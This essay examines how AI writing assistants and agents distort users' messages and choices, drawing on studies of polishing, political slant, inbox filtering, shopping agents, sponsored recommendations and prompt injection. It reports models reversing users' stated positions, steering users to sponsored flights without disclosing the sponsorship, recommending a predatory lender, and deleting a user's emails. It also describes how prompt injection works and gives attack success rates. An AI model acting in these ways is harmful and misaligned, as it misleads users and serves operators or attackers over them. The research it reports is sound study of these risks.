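The shifts of 0.010 and 0.042 are distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings **a** and **b** is their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

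The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. Abdulhai and colleagues also reduced each embedding to two numbers and drew every revision as an arrow from the first draft to the second. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were mostly long and pointed the same way, toward an area of the plot with no human essays.

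The plot is good evidence that the models made the essays more alike, but much weaker evidence that they changed what the essays claimed. An embedding reflects topic, vocabulary, formality and length together, so a model that replaced "I think" with "it is evident" in all 86 essays could produce parallel arrows without changing any essay's position on self-driving cars.

A small embedding distance doesn't prove that the meaning survived, either. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives the example of an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent fits the first claim but not the second. Only one word changes, so the embeddings are likely to be very close. The same is probably true of Claude's reversal of the student's comparison, which swapped the two sides but kept most of the words. Researchers who use embedding similarity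 to check meaning should first test whether it catches known changes of this kind.

### Emotion and voice

Polishing can also remove information about the writer's mood. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four fairly small open models to polish thousands of messages before sending, while keeping their meaning. People had already rated the messages for hostility, politeness, distress and other qualities. A separate model, trained on human messages, then estimated the same qualities from the original and the polished text.

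Llama 3.1 8B turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but loses the contempt. Across all the comments rated for hostility, the correlation between the reading model's estimates and the human ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.35 after Llama polished the comments. For politeness, it fell from 0.58 to 0.39. Llama preserved topic and positive or negative sentiment almost completely, so checking either would have missed the problem.

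The loss depended heavily on the model. Llama changed 36% of the text and kept 42% of the hostility signal, while Qwen3-14B changed 10% and kept 94%. But rewriting does not have to remove hostility. When the researchers translated the messages into German and back, 21% of the text changed and 92% of the signal survived. Profanity and repeated punctuation are among the main ways people show anger in writing, and Llama removed them from 82% and 84%, respectively, of the messages that contained them.

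Polished messages, however, seemed more distressed than the originals at every level of distress, and the increase was largest for the calmest writers. Elena's fear might therefore come through better than the invented example suggests, but a nurse would find it harder to tell her message from that of a mildly worried patient.

A model retrained on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost hostility signal, because polishing had made many different messages nearly identical. Only models were tested as readers, so the results apply most directly to platforms that sort messages automatically. A person who knows the sender may notice that something is wrong, but could not recover the original wording.

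Users often want a rewrite to remove hostility. Someone who drafts an angry email may be grateful for a calmer version, and so may the recipient. Removing the anger is a problem if the sender wanted it to show or the recipient needs to know about it. In a simulation where half of the senders polished their messages with Llama, ranking messages by hostility identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided, but 6% of those who polished. A moderator looking for threats could miss nearly all of the most hostile senders who used Llama.

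Voice is harder to measure than anger, since it depends on many small habits. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal stories, they expanded contractions and used first-person words less often. "I can't stop crying" and "I cannot stop crying" make the same claim, but the second sounds more like someone looking back on a bad time than someone who is crying now.

A request to preserve the voice fixed some of these changes. Generic rewriting made clauses that describe events rarer, and the request removed 97% of that effect. But the rewritten stories still contained more looking back and fewer words such as "because". Chen and Chen tried a similar request to keep the writer's exact tone. One model did not follow it, and any model that did changed almost nothing, which is probably the right result for a user who likes her own style.

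### Directional bias on contested topics

Unlike a habit of making every opinion stronger, a directional bias moves supporters and opponents of gun control toward the same side.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families for such biases in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (first published in May 2026, since extended). The models turned human arguments into social media posts or improved existing posts on 13 contested topics. They had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning, and were asked to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging.

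Five classifiers, each built on a different embedding model, scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The bias of one edit is

β = *y* − *x*

where *x* is the score of the original and *y* the score of the edited text. One writer joked that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly", and added the hashtag #feminist. Llama changed this to "makes me unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of about +0.26. The researchers averaged β over equal numbers of posts for and against each topic, so that a general tendency to strengthen opinions would mostly cancel out.

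All nine models showed directional biases, though not on every topic. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it made them more supportive of abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the acknowledgment of climate change, and more opposed to atheism. These shifts don't clearly match any one party's program. Some may come from a general preference for positive statements, since it is easier to make a post upbeat by supporting something than by opposing it.

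The researchers reasonably assumed that few users would publish an edit that reversed their own position, so they left these edits out of the main analysis and counted them separately. The table shows how often they occurred with Gemma and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. The gun control and death penalty results come from turning arguments into posts, and the others from improving posts.

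| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | under 1% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Gun control | under 1% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | under 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Some of these reversals are obvious to any reader. One writer sarcastically called a report of summer ice cracking "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral turned this into a sincere post about thinning ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

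Others may be errors by the classifiers, which agreed with the human labels on 82% of the feminism posts and 92% of the climate posts. Such lopsided rates could not come from random errors, but they could come from systematic ones. For example, if the classifiers tend to label friendly posts as supporting feminism, any polite rewrite would seem to favor it. No human scored the edited posts, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

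The researchers also asked the models to write their own statement about each topic. A model's stated opinion and the bias in its edits had a correlation of .41, so stated opinion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in bias. Atheism was the clearest exception, because the models wrote favorably about it but tended to shift other people's posts against it. One post argued that God is impossible because miracles are impossible, and Llama's version suggested that calling miracles impossible limits God's power. A developer who tested only what a model says about atheism would therefore expect its edits to favor atheism.

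AI rewriting can also make people sound more extreme, though the essays about money might suggest that it makes them sound neutral. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared paragraphs that 1,501 people in the UK wrote about political proposals with AI paragraphs that the same people could edit. Readers who did not know which was which rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. These models had to argue for the position or reasons each writer gave them, while the essay writers in the American study could ask for help with an open question. Models may exaggerate a position they are given but avoid taking a side when they aren't given one.

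### How small biases could add up

A bias of a few hundredths may not matter in one post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask what happens if people keep reading each other's edited posts and adjusting their views. It extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists have used since 1990 to describe how opinions spread. The opinion of person *i* at the next step is

*xᵢ*(*t*+1) = *λᵢxᵢ*(0) + (1 − *λᵢ*) Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*(*t*))

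Here *xᵢ*(0) is the person's initial view, and *λᵢ*, called stubbornness, is the weight that the person keeps giving it. The rest of the weight goes to what other people appear to think. *Wᵢⱼ* is the influence of person *j* on person *i*, and each person's influences add up to 1. The function *f* is the AI's edit. In its simplest form,

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

so the edit mixes the writer's opinion *x* with a fixed opinion *v*. If *m* is 1, the AI changes nothing, and smaller values of *m* mean a stronger pull toward *v*.

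Suppose everyone has the same stubbornness and starts with the same opinion. Everyone then sees the same edited opinion, so the shape of the network no longer matters, and the formula becomes

*x*(*t*+1) = *λx*(0) + (1 − *λ*)[*mx*(*t*) + (1 − *m*)*v*]

Suppose stubbornness is 0.2, *m* is 0.9, *v* is 0.8 and the initial opinion is 0.5. The AI's first edit changes the opinion expressed in a post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. After reading such posts, people hold the opinion 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They write from this new opinion, the AI edits their posts again, and after the next round of reading their opinion is about 0.541. Each increase is 72% as large as the last (0.8 × 0.9), so the total increase approaches 0.024 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.086.

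Algebra gives the same answer. Opinions stop moving when *x*(*t*+1) equals *x*(*t*), which happens at

*x** = [*λx*(0) + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)*v*] ÷ [1 − *m*(1 − *λ*)] = 0.164 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.586

The final shift is therefore nearly three times as large as the shift from a single edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that the same multiplier, (1 − *λ*) ÷ [*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)], applies to the average opinion even if people start with different views, as long as everyone is equally stubborn and the influence each person exerts also adds up to 1.

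Much of the result depends on low stubbornness. At 0.2, people give other people's posts four times as much weight as their own initial view, which is hard to believe for a topic like abortion. If stubbornness were 0.5, the final shift would be about 0.027, slightly less than the shift from one edit. The shift in the original example would also fall, from 0.086 to 0.05, if the AI edited only half of the posts that each person read.

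The model also assumes that the AI shifts posts in the same direction every time, that readers take edited posts at face value, and that no outside news interrupts the process. Real readers discount some posts, and they may discount more if everything starts to sound alike. The equations show that a small bias can grow, but they can't show that this has happened on any platform.

The researchers then ran simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter data contained about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. The simulations used edits made by Gemma 3 12B instead of the simple formula. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the average opinion moved toward the AI's bias, and the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average effect of a single round of edits. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favored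 the smaller side.

Only the connections between users were real in these simulations, and the researchers drew each user's initial opinion and stubbornness at random. The multiplier of 8.9 was the highest across many combinations of settings. Gemma reversed opinions more often than GPT-5.6 Luna on most topics, so a platform with a better model might see much smaller shifts. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, the study's main real example, ran for more than two years before the company withdrew it in 2026.

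### X's "Explain this post"

An AI can also change how people understand a message without altering it. The social network X has a button that asks its model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited this feature with 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They sent each post to Grok 4.1 Fast five times with the instructions that X had published, and collected 1,170 statements of context. A judge model, GPT-5.4, classified each statement as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

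For posts that supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements agreed with the post, 10% disagreed, and most were neutral. For posts that opposed abortion, a majority of the statements agreed and 4% disagreed. After accounting for repeated answers about the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post that opposed abortion than one that supported abortion rights, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

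X's instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed each one in turn to find the source of the slant. Only one made a significant difference, a request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Adding it to the other three increased the gap by about 20 points. Without it, the slant was too small to distinguish from chance.

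The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it includes an instruction for Grok to remain objective. X may not have intended the slant. "Based" is internet slang for bold and unconcerned with what others think, and a model may have learned to associate it with conservative opinions. A platform could introduce a political slant through one vague phrase, and could remove it just as easily if it checked.

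The audit covered one topic, and its posts were ten years old. The researchers also ran X's published instructions through a service for developers, so the live feature may behave differently. Still, publishing the instructions made it possible to find the cause of the slant. If the instructions had been secret, outsiders could have measured the slant but only guessed at its cause.

### Suggested replies

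Some tools suggest replies before the user has written anything. Gmail's Smart Reply, for example, offered three short answers to an email. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) describes research at Cornell, later replicated at Stanford, which found that these suggestions were overly positive. The suggestions for an email proposing a meeting might be "Sounds good!", "See you then!" and "Tuesday works for me!"

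None of these is false, and each is harmless if Tuesday does work. But if Elena's clinic offers her nine o'clock and her bus arrives at ten, the menu lacks the answer she needs. She can type it herself, but if she is tired she may tap the nearest answer and then miss the appointment or pay for a taxi.

Longer suggestions can steer what people think about as well as how they phrase it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) used interviews and writing sessions to study how people wrote with an assistant designed to be opinionated. The writers kept some control by accepting only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. They then rewrote its suggestions with their own experiences and reasons, which can make an argument more convincing to the person who makes it.

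The study used an assistant built to take sides, so it doesn't measure how strongly an ordinary one steers people. It still shows why agreeing with every word is a poor test of influence, since a writer can agree with three good arguments for a policy and never think of the two against it.

### How recipients judge AI-written messages

Suggested replies also affect the person who receives them. Chen and Chen describe experiments by Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) in which suggested replies made conversations faster and more positive, but people judged a partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using them. Chen and Chen also describe an experiment in which people thought that a friend who had used AI to write to them had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship.

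*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers a reason. Participants read invented apologies and accusations, some labeled as written with AI help. They regarded the labeled messages as weaker evidence of whether the sender was warm or cold. This makes sense for an apology, which is partly a sign that someone has thought about what they did. Readers can learn less about the sender from a moving apology if a model can write one for anyone.

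However, Zhu and Molnar (2026) found that most people never considered that a personal message might be machine-written until someone told them, and then judged the sender insincere. Unsuspecting readers may even prefer the AI's version. In a game with real money, Röttger and colleagues let readers send up to 20 pence to the writer of a political paragraph, trusting the writer to return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more on average to writers who had used AI, without knowing that those writers had used it.

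Senders therefore have a reason not to mention AI help, since hiding it can increase trust and admitting it can reduce it. Readers also suspect people who wrote every word themselves. Stanford HAI reports that when readers knew AI had written some of a group of Airbnb profiles, they trusted any profile less if it seemed formulaic or odd.

A label that distinguishes kinds of help might be fairer, because the clinic would learn something about Elena's sincerity from knowing that an AI invented her apology, but not from knowing that it corrected her spelling. Most current evidence is about general labels, so we don't yet know whether readers would care about the difference.

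### Whether users can correct the drafts themselves

Defenders of writing assistants can reply that users can edit the AI's version, reject it or ask for another, and that many people want help with tone because they find it hard. Someone writing in a second language may sound rude without meaning to, and the AI's version may be closer to what she meant than her own draft.

There is good evidence that people want AI help with their writing. Röttger and colleagues had participants write a paragraph, then gave them an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those, they said it expressed their opinion better. Saving effort can't explain the preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

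They may have been right. The study measured distortion against the writer's own paragraph, which may understate how strongly a poor writer feels. Some of the added confidence and extremity may therefore have corrected weak writing rather than distorted an opinion, and the AI did make its largest changes where the writer's own text was weakest. But it moved the text toward the same confident style whether the writer's opinion was strong or mild, and that can't have been a correction for every writer.

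There is much less support for the claim that users will catch unwanted changes. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small. They rated the acceptability of AI making them seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer, but many then chose paragraphs that did both.

To test whether people were unaware of the problem, the researchers showed a new group a warning, such as that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Participants had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. This is unsurprising, because a general warning doesn't show writers which of their sentences have changed.

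Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position also helped little. It reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase fell to 3.4 points when the system generated several versions, predicted how readers would perceive each one, and chose the version closest to the writer's position. But the share of cases in which people preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen versions sounded less clear and confident.

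Participants had little at stake, and someone writing to a landlord or an employer may check a draft more carefully. The models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o) are also old. Newer ones could distort less, but a developer that trains mainly on what users prefer has little reason to reduce the distortion.

The user's right to reject an edit is therefore a good reason to allow changes that they asked for and can easily see, such as a softer greeting, but a poor reason to allow changes in what the message claims. For Elena's email to the clinic, the safest request is to correct only the spelling. If she also wants a calmer tone, the assistant could soften the first sentence but keep the five calls, the word "may" and the fact that she is scared to take the tablets.

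## Choosing for the user in inboxes and on the web

Elena can reread a polished draft before she sends it, but she has no similar chance to catch the mistake if her assistant hides an email from her clinic. Her inbox looks the same whether the assistant hid ninety newsletters or eighty-nine newsletters and the clinic's warning about her tablets.

An agent that shops for Elena can fail in the same way. Everything it writes about the blood-pressure monitor it recommends may be true, so checking whether its claims are supported would reveal no errors. The failure is in coverage, which Elena can't measure without seeing the monitors the agent passed over.

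She also notices some of the assistant's mistakes more easily than others. She sees a useless coupon at the top of her inbox at once and can tell the assistant to stop showing coupons, but she learns about a message it wrongly hid only if the sender follows up or something goes wrong. Most of her complaints will therefore be about seeing too much, and an assistant that adapts to them could hide more and more.

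### How an inbox filter works

An AI filter typically reads each message, estimates how much it matters, ranks it against the others, hides the lowest-ranked ones and summarizes some of the rest. Any of these steps could cause the user to miss the clinic's email.

An email filter may receive only part of a message. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) tested models for Foyer, an agent that sorts one person's mail in Italian and English. The models received only the sender, the subject and the first 1,500 characters of the body. That is enough for most emails, but the model would miss a deadline in the last paragraph of a long one.

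Estimating importance is harder, because it depends largely on who the sender is to the user. When Lucca asked three models to infer this from a single message, the best was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. Looking up how the inbox's owner had labeled other emails from the same address gave the right answer 98.6% of the time. But this worked only for the 63% of emails whose sender appeared elsewhere in the sample, so a clinic's email from a new address would still be hard to judge.

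Ranking adds another problem because a message's rank depends on what else arrives that day. The clinic's polite email could rank below a shop's "URGENT: 20% off today". If the assistant shows only the top ten messages, it will hide something important on any day when more than ten matter. Even if the assistant shows the clinic's email, the summary may mention only the new entrance on Mill Street.

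Elena can still recover a hidden email if she thinks to look for it, but a user could not recover the emails an agent deleted from their inbox in February 2026.

### When to show a message

If the assistant shows a message, Elena spends time reading it whether or not it matters. Call this cost *r*. If the assistant hides it, she pays the cost of missing it, *m*, but only if it matters, which has probability *p*. The expected cost of hiding the message is therefore *p* × *m*, and the assistant should show it if

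*p* × *m* > *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* ÷ *m*

Suppose that Elena needs six seconds to look at a message, and that she would lose an hour by missing one like the clinic's. The assistant should show her such a message if the chance that it matters is above 6 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.17%, so it should show the message even if it is 99% sure that it doesn't matter. For a coupon that might save her a minute, the threshold is 10%. A filter that uses one cutoff for all mail will have the wrong cutoff for at least one of these messages.

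The rule assumes that Elena reads whatever the assistant shows her, but she will start to skim if the list gets long, so each extra message makes her a little more likely to miss the others. The rule also works only if the model estimates small probabilities accurately. A model that estimates 0.1% when the true probability is 1% will hide the clinic's email.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a filter. Suppose Elena gets 200 messages a day and 1% of them are important. A filter that catches 95% of the important ones misses one every ten days, or about three a month. A filter that hides everything misses all sixty important messages a month, but it is 99% accurate because it is right about the other 198 messages each day. If the first filter also shows 5% of the unimportant messages, its accuracy is only 95%, though it is clearly the better filter.

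Whether three missed messages a month are acceptable depends on the time saved. The better filter hides about 188 messages a day, which saves Elena 19 minutes, or more than nine hours a month. She benefits overall if a missed message harms her less, on average, than losing about three hours would. That may well be true of most messages, but the harm from missing one warning about a drug interaction could outweigh years of saved time.

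Elena would have trouble finding out how many important messages she was missing. Only about one in 1,900 hidden messages is important, so if she checked ten at random every day, she would find an important one about twice a year.

### Evidence from a working inbox

Foyer was already in daily use when Lucca checked the message-type labels it had been showing against the inbox owner's own labels for 231 emails. Foyer's labels were right 28% of the time, while calling every email an "update" would have been right 57% of the time. The sample overrepresented some kinds of mail, so 28% isn't the everyday rate, but the labels were close to useless, and nobody had noticed before the check.

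Lucca then compared eleven systems. One was a simple classifier trained on the words in about 200 of the owner's emails. Others included Google's Gemma 4 language models and Nimble, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Of the 231 emails, 68 needed a reply or some other action.

| System | Accuracy at recognizing noise | Emails needing action that it ignored | Noise left in the inbox |
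|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 90% | 12 of 68 (18%) | 4 emails |
| Nimble v4-max | 86% | 8 of 68 (12%) | 19 emails |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81% | 3 of 68 (4%) | 40 emails |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77% | 5 of 68 (7%) | 46 emails |

The simple classifier, the most accurate system in the table, ignored the most mail that needed action. It was also the least annoying, because it left almost no noise and created only two useless tasks, while Gemma 4 26B created 19. To compare them, Lucca gave one penalty point for each useless task or leftover noise email, half a point for each unneeded draft, and *c* points for each missed email. The classifier had fewer penalty points than Gemma as long as *c* was below 6.7. At *c* = 10, it had 129.5 points and Gemma had 99.5.

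Most people would probably accept more than ten useless notifications to avoid missing one email from a doctor, so the less accurate model suits them better. The classifier can also improve without retraining. When Lucca set its threshold for a *c* of 10, it ignored seven important emails instead of twelve but let through 33 noise emails instead of four. Its weighted error total was then too close to Gemma's to tell them apart with a sample of this size.

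The study covers one inbox and one reviewer, who saw model suggestions while labeling. Two other people labeled 60 of the emails without those suggestions, and their agreement with the owner about which ones needed a reply was hardly better than chance (0.15 and 0.05, where 1 is perfect). This is understandable, since they didn't know the senders, but it means a filter that works well for an average user could work badly for Elena, and a provider can't easily hire outsiders to find out.

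Doctors' offices face a similar choice when they use AI to sort messages from patients. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) argues that missing an urgent case is usually worse than flagging a mild one, and that tests should therefore count missed urgent cases separately. This count would also be useful for ordinary email.

### From a vague request to a purchase

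Suppose Elena now tells an agent, "Buy me a good blood-pressure monitor." The agent searches, compares some of the results, orders one and reports back. A search engine would have given her a page of links, but an AI system can return a single answer, as Rondina and colleagues point out.

"Good" might mean accurate, cheap, easy to read or large enough for her arm. If Elena doesn't specify, the model has to assume something. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied these assumptions with ACES, a simulated online shop that shows eight products on a page. They told the models that the customer had no particular requirements and asked them to choose what would suit a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. A customer with a vague request could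 get a different watch depending on which model she used.

When the request named a budget, a color or a brand, the newest of these models almost never made a mistake. So Elena can avoid much of the problem by saying what she needs, but a first-time buyer may not know that monitors come with different cuff sizes.

### The first item, the best-rated item and the first offer

With no clear goal to go by, an agent may rely on a proxy, such as an item's position on the page. Allouah and colleagues tested this by randomly changing the position, price, rating and badges of the products in 500 arrangements for each of eight categories. They then estimated a score *U* for every product, such that the probability of buying product *j* is

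*P*(*j*) = e^*U*(*j*) ÷ Σₖ e^*U*(*k*)

where the sum covers all eight products. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies its odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9, so a product that would otherwise sell 10% of the time sells 24% of the time. The table shows what several changes would do to such a product.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
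|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Ratings and badges are reasonable clues to quality, but the row in which a product appeared was random. Even so, for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row made up for roughly a doubling of the price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made up for a price increase of about 17%. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. An instruction to prioritize price worked better because it made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, although some position bias remained.

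The models also made simple mistakes. When one product was identical to the others except for a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. The models made fewer of these errors as the differences grew, so most of the errors would do a user little harm.

People may be swayed by position at least as easily as agents are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most language models when the order of the options was random, and more in humans. If Elena shopped on her phone herself, she might also buy the first monitor she saw. But people's habits vary, whereas a model applies the same preferences for everyone who uses it, so a seller who discovers those preferences can exploit them on a large scale.

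Agents that negotiate with sellers can have a stronger bias toward whoever answers first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a market that Microsoft built for experiments, in which up to 100 AI customers dealt with up to 300 AI businesses. A typical customer wanted certain dishes from a restaurant with, say, live music. The benefit to the customer was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

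where *P* is the price paid and *F* is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V*, the value of getting what the customer wanted, is twice the average price of the dishes.

The models chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This matters more when the first proposal is unsuitable. If the dishes usually cost $20, *V* is $40. Accepting a suitable offer at $18 instead of waiting for one at $15 reduces the benefit from $25 to $22. Accepting a restaurant without live music at $15 gives a benefit of −$15, because the customer has paid for something she didn't want.

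When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suggest that unsuitable businesses filled the models' context and made the early offers more likely to be poor. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search returned only the three best matches, so these two could compare offers well when the selection had already been made.

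All of these models are more than a year old, and their successors may wait longer and compare more carefully. But upgrades can also change what people buy. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in ACES switched from the bottom row to the top row.

### Pages that steer the agent

Sellers can also write their pages to appeal to agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's sales didn't change significantly in three-quarters of the cases, but in the rest they sometimes rose sharply. One phone cover's share of sales rose by 23.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

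Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the power of such wording in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of the first, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the added sentence at a price *g* percent higher, the value of the sentence is

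PE = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

In 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six of the sentences and other cues differed widely in how much of a price increase they could offset, from 1.6% to 21.4%, even though products with any of the six were chosen at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. On a $100 pair of headphones, one seller could charge $1.60 more and another $21.40 more without losing the sale to an otherwise identical product.

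A best-seller claim may be true and useful, so paying extra for it isn't always irrational. But some of the wording contained no new information. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" means the same as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", yet it produced one of the largest premiums in the study. The shopper would pay that premium without seeing the sentence that caused it.

False claims are a more serious danger. In the Microsoft market, some restaurants advertised fake awards, fake reviews or false reports of food poisoning at their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to restaurants that lied. An agent could check an award outside the restaurant's own page, but this takes time, and most of the models in this market hardly compared offers at all.

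### Sponsored recommendations

Sometimes the company that runs an assistant steers its recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favor certain airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one for a little over half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models were more likely to recommend it to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

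Customers of a booking site may expect it to promote its partners, but some models rarely disclosed that a flight was sponsored. GPT-5.1 did not mention the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did not in 98%. Some models also promoted services that were likely to harm the user. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of trials with a user who needed money.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. The request probably works because it is hard to recommend the more expensive sponsored flight directly beneath a table that shows both prices. The table doesn't help if the operator removed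 the cheaper flight before the model saw the list, or if the agent buys the ticket without showing the user anything.

Real shoppers are easy to steer too. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

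| How the system promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

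Placement alone did little, but persuasion nearly tripled the rate. Labels and an advance warning reduced it by less than six points, which could be due to chance. An honest operator should still label a paid placement, but the label doesn't make it acceptable for an assistant to argue for the product. A safer rule would let operators pay for a labeled position in a list but require the assistant to describe every item in the same neutral way.

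The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar for their book, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. A sponsor that pays to promote an overpriced flight could do more harm.

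### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text meant to give the agent a new task, whereas persuasive wording is meant to make an option look better. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Training makes the model likely to obey only the user, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic notes that any page, embedded document or advertisement could carry a hidden instruction, and that a browsing agent can do a lot of harm if it follows one, because it can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

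Developers measure the risk by attacking their own models and counting how often they succeed. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many times the attacker can try:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
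| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browsing scenarios | 0% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the others. Both took them from Anthropic's own safety reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes that model as significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

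This is real progress, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out some risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing what fails, and they can reach many users at once. If only one attempt in a thousand works and a million agents read the same hostile page, about a thousand of them will follow its instructions.

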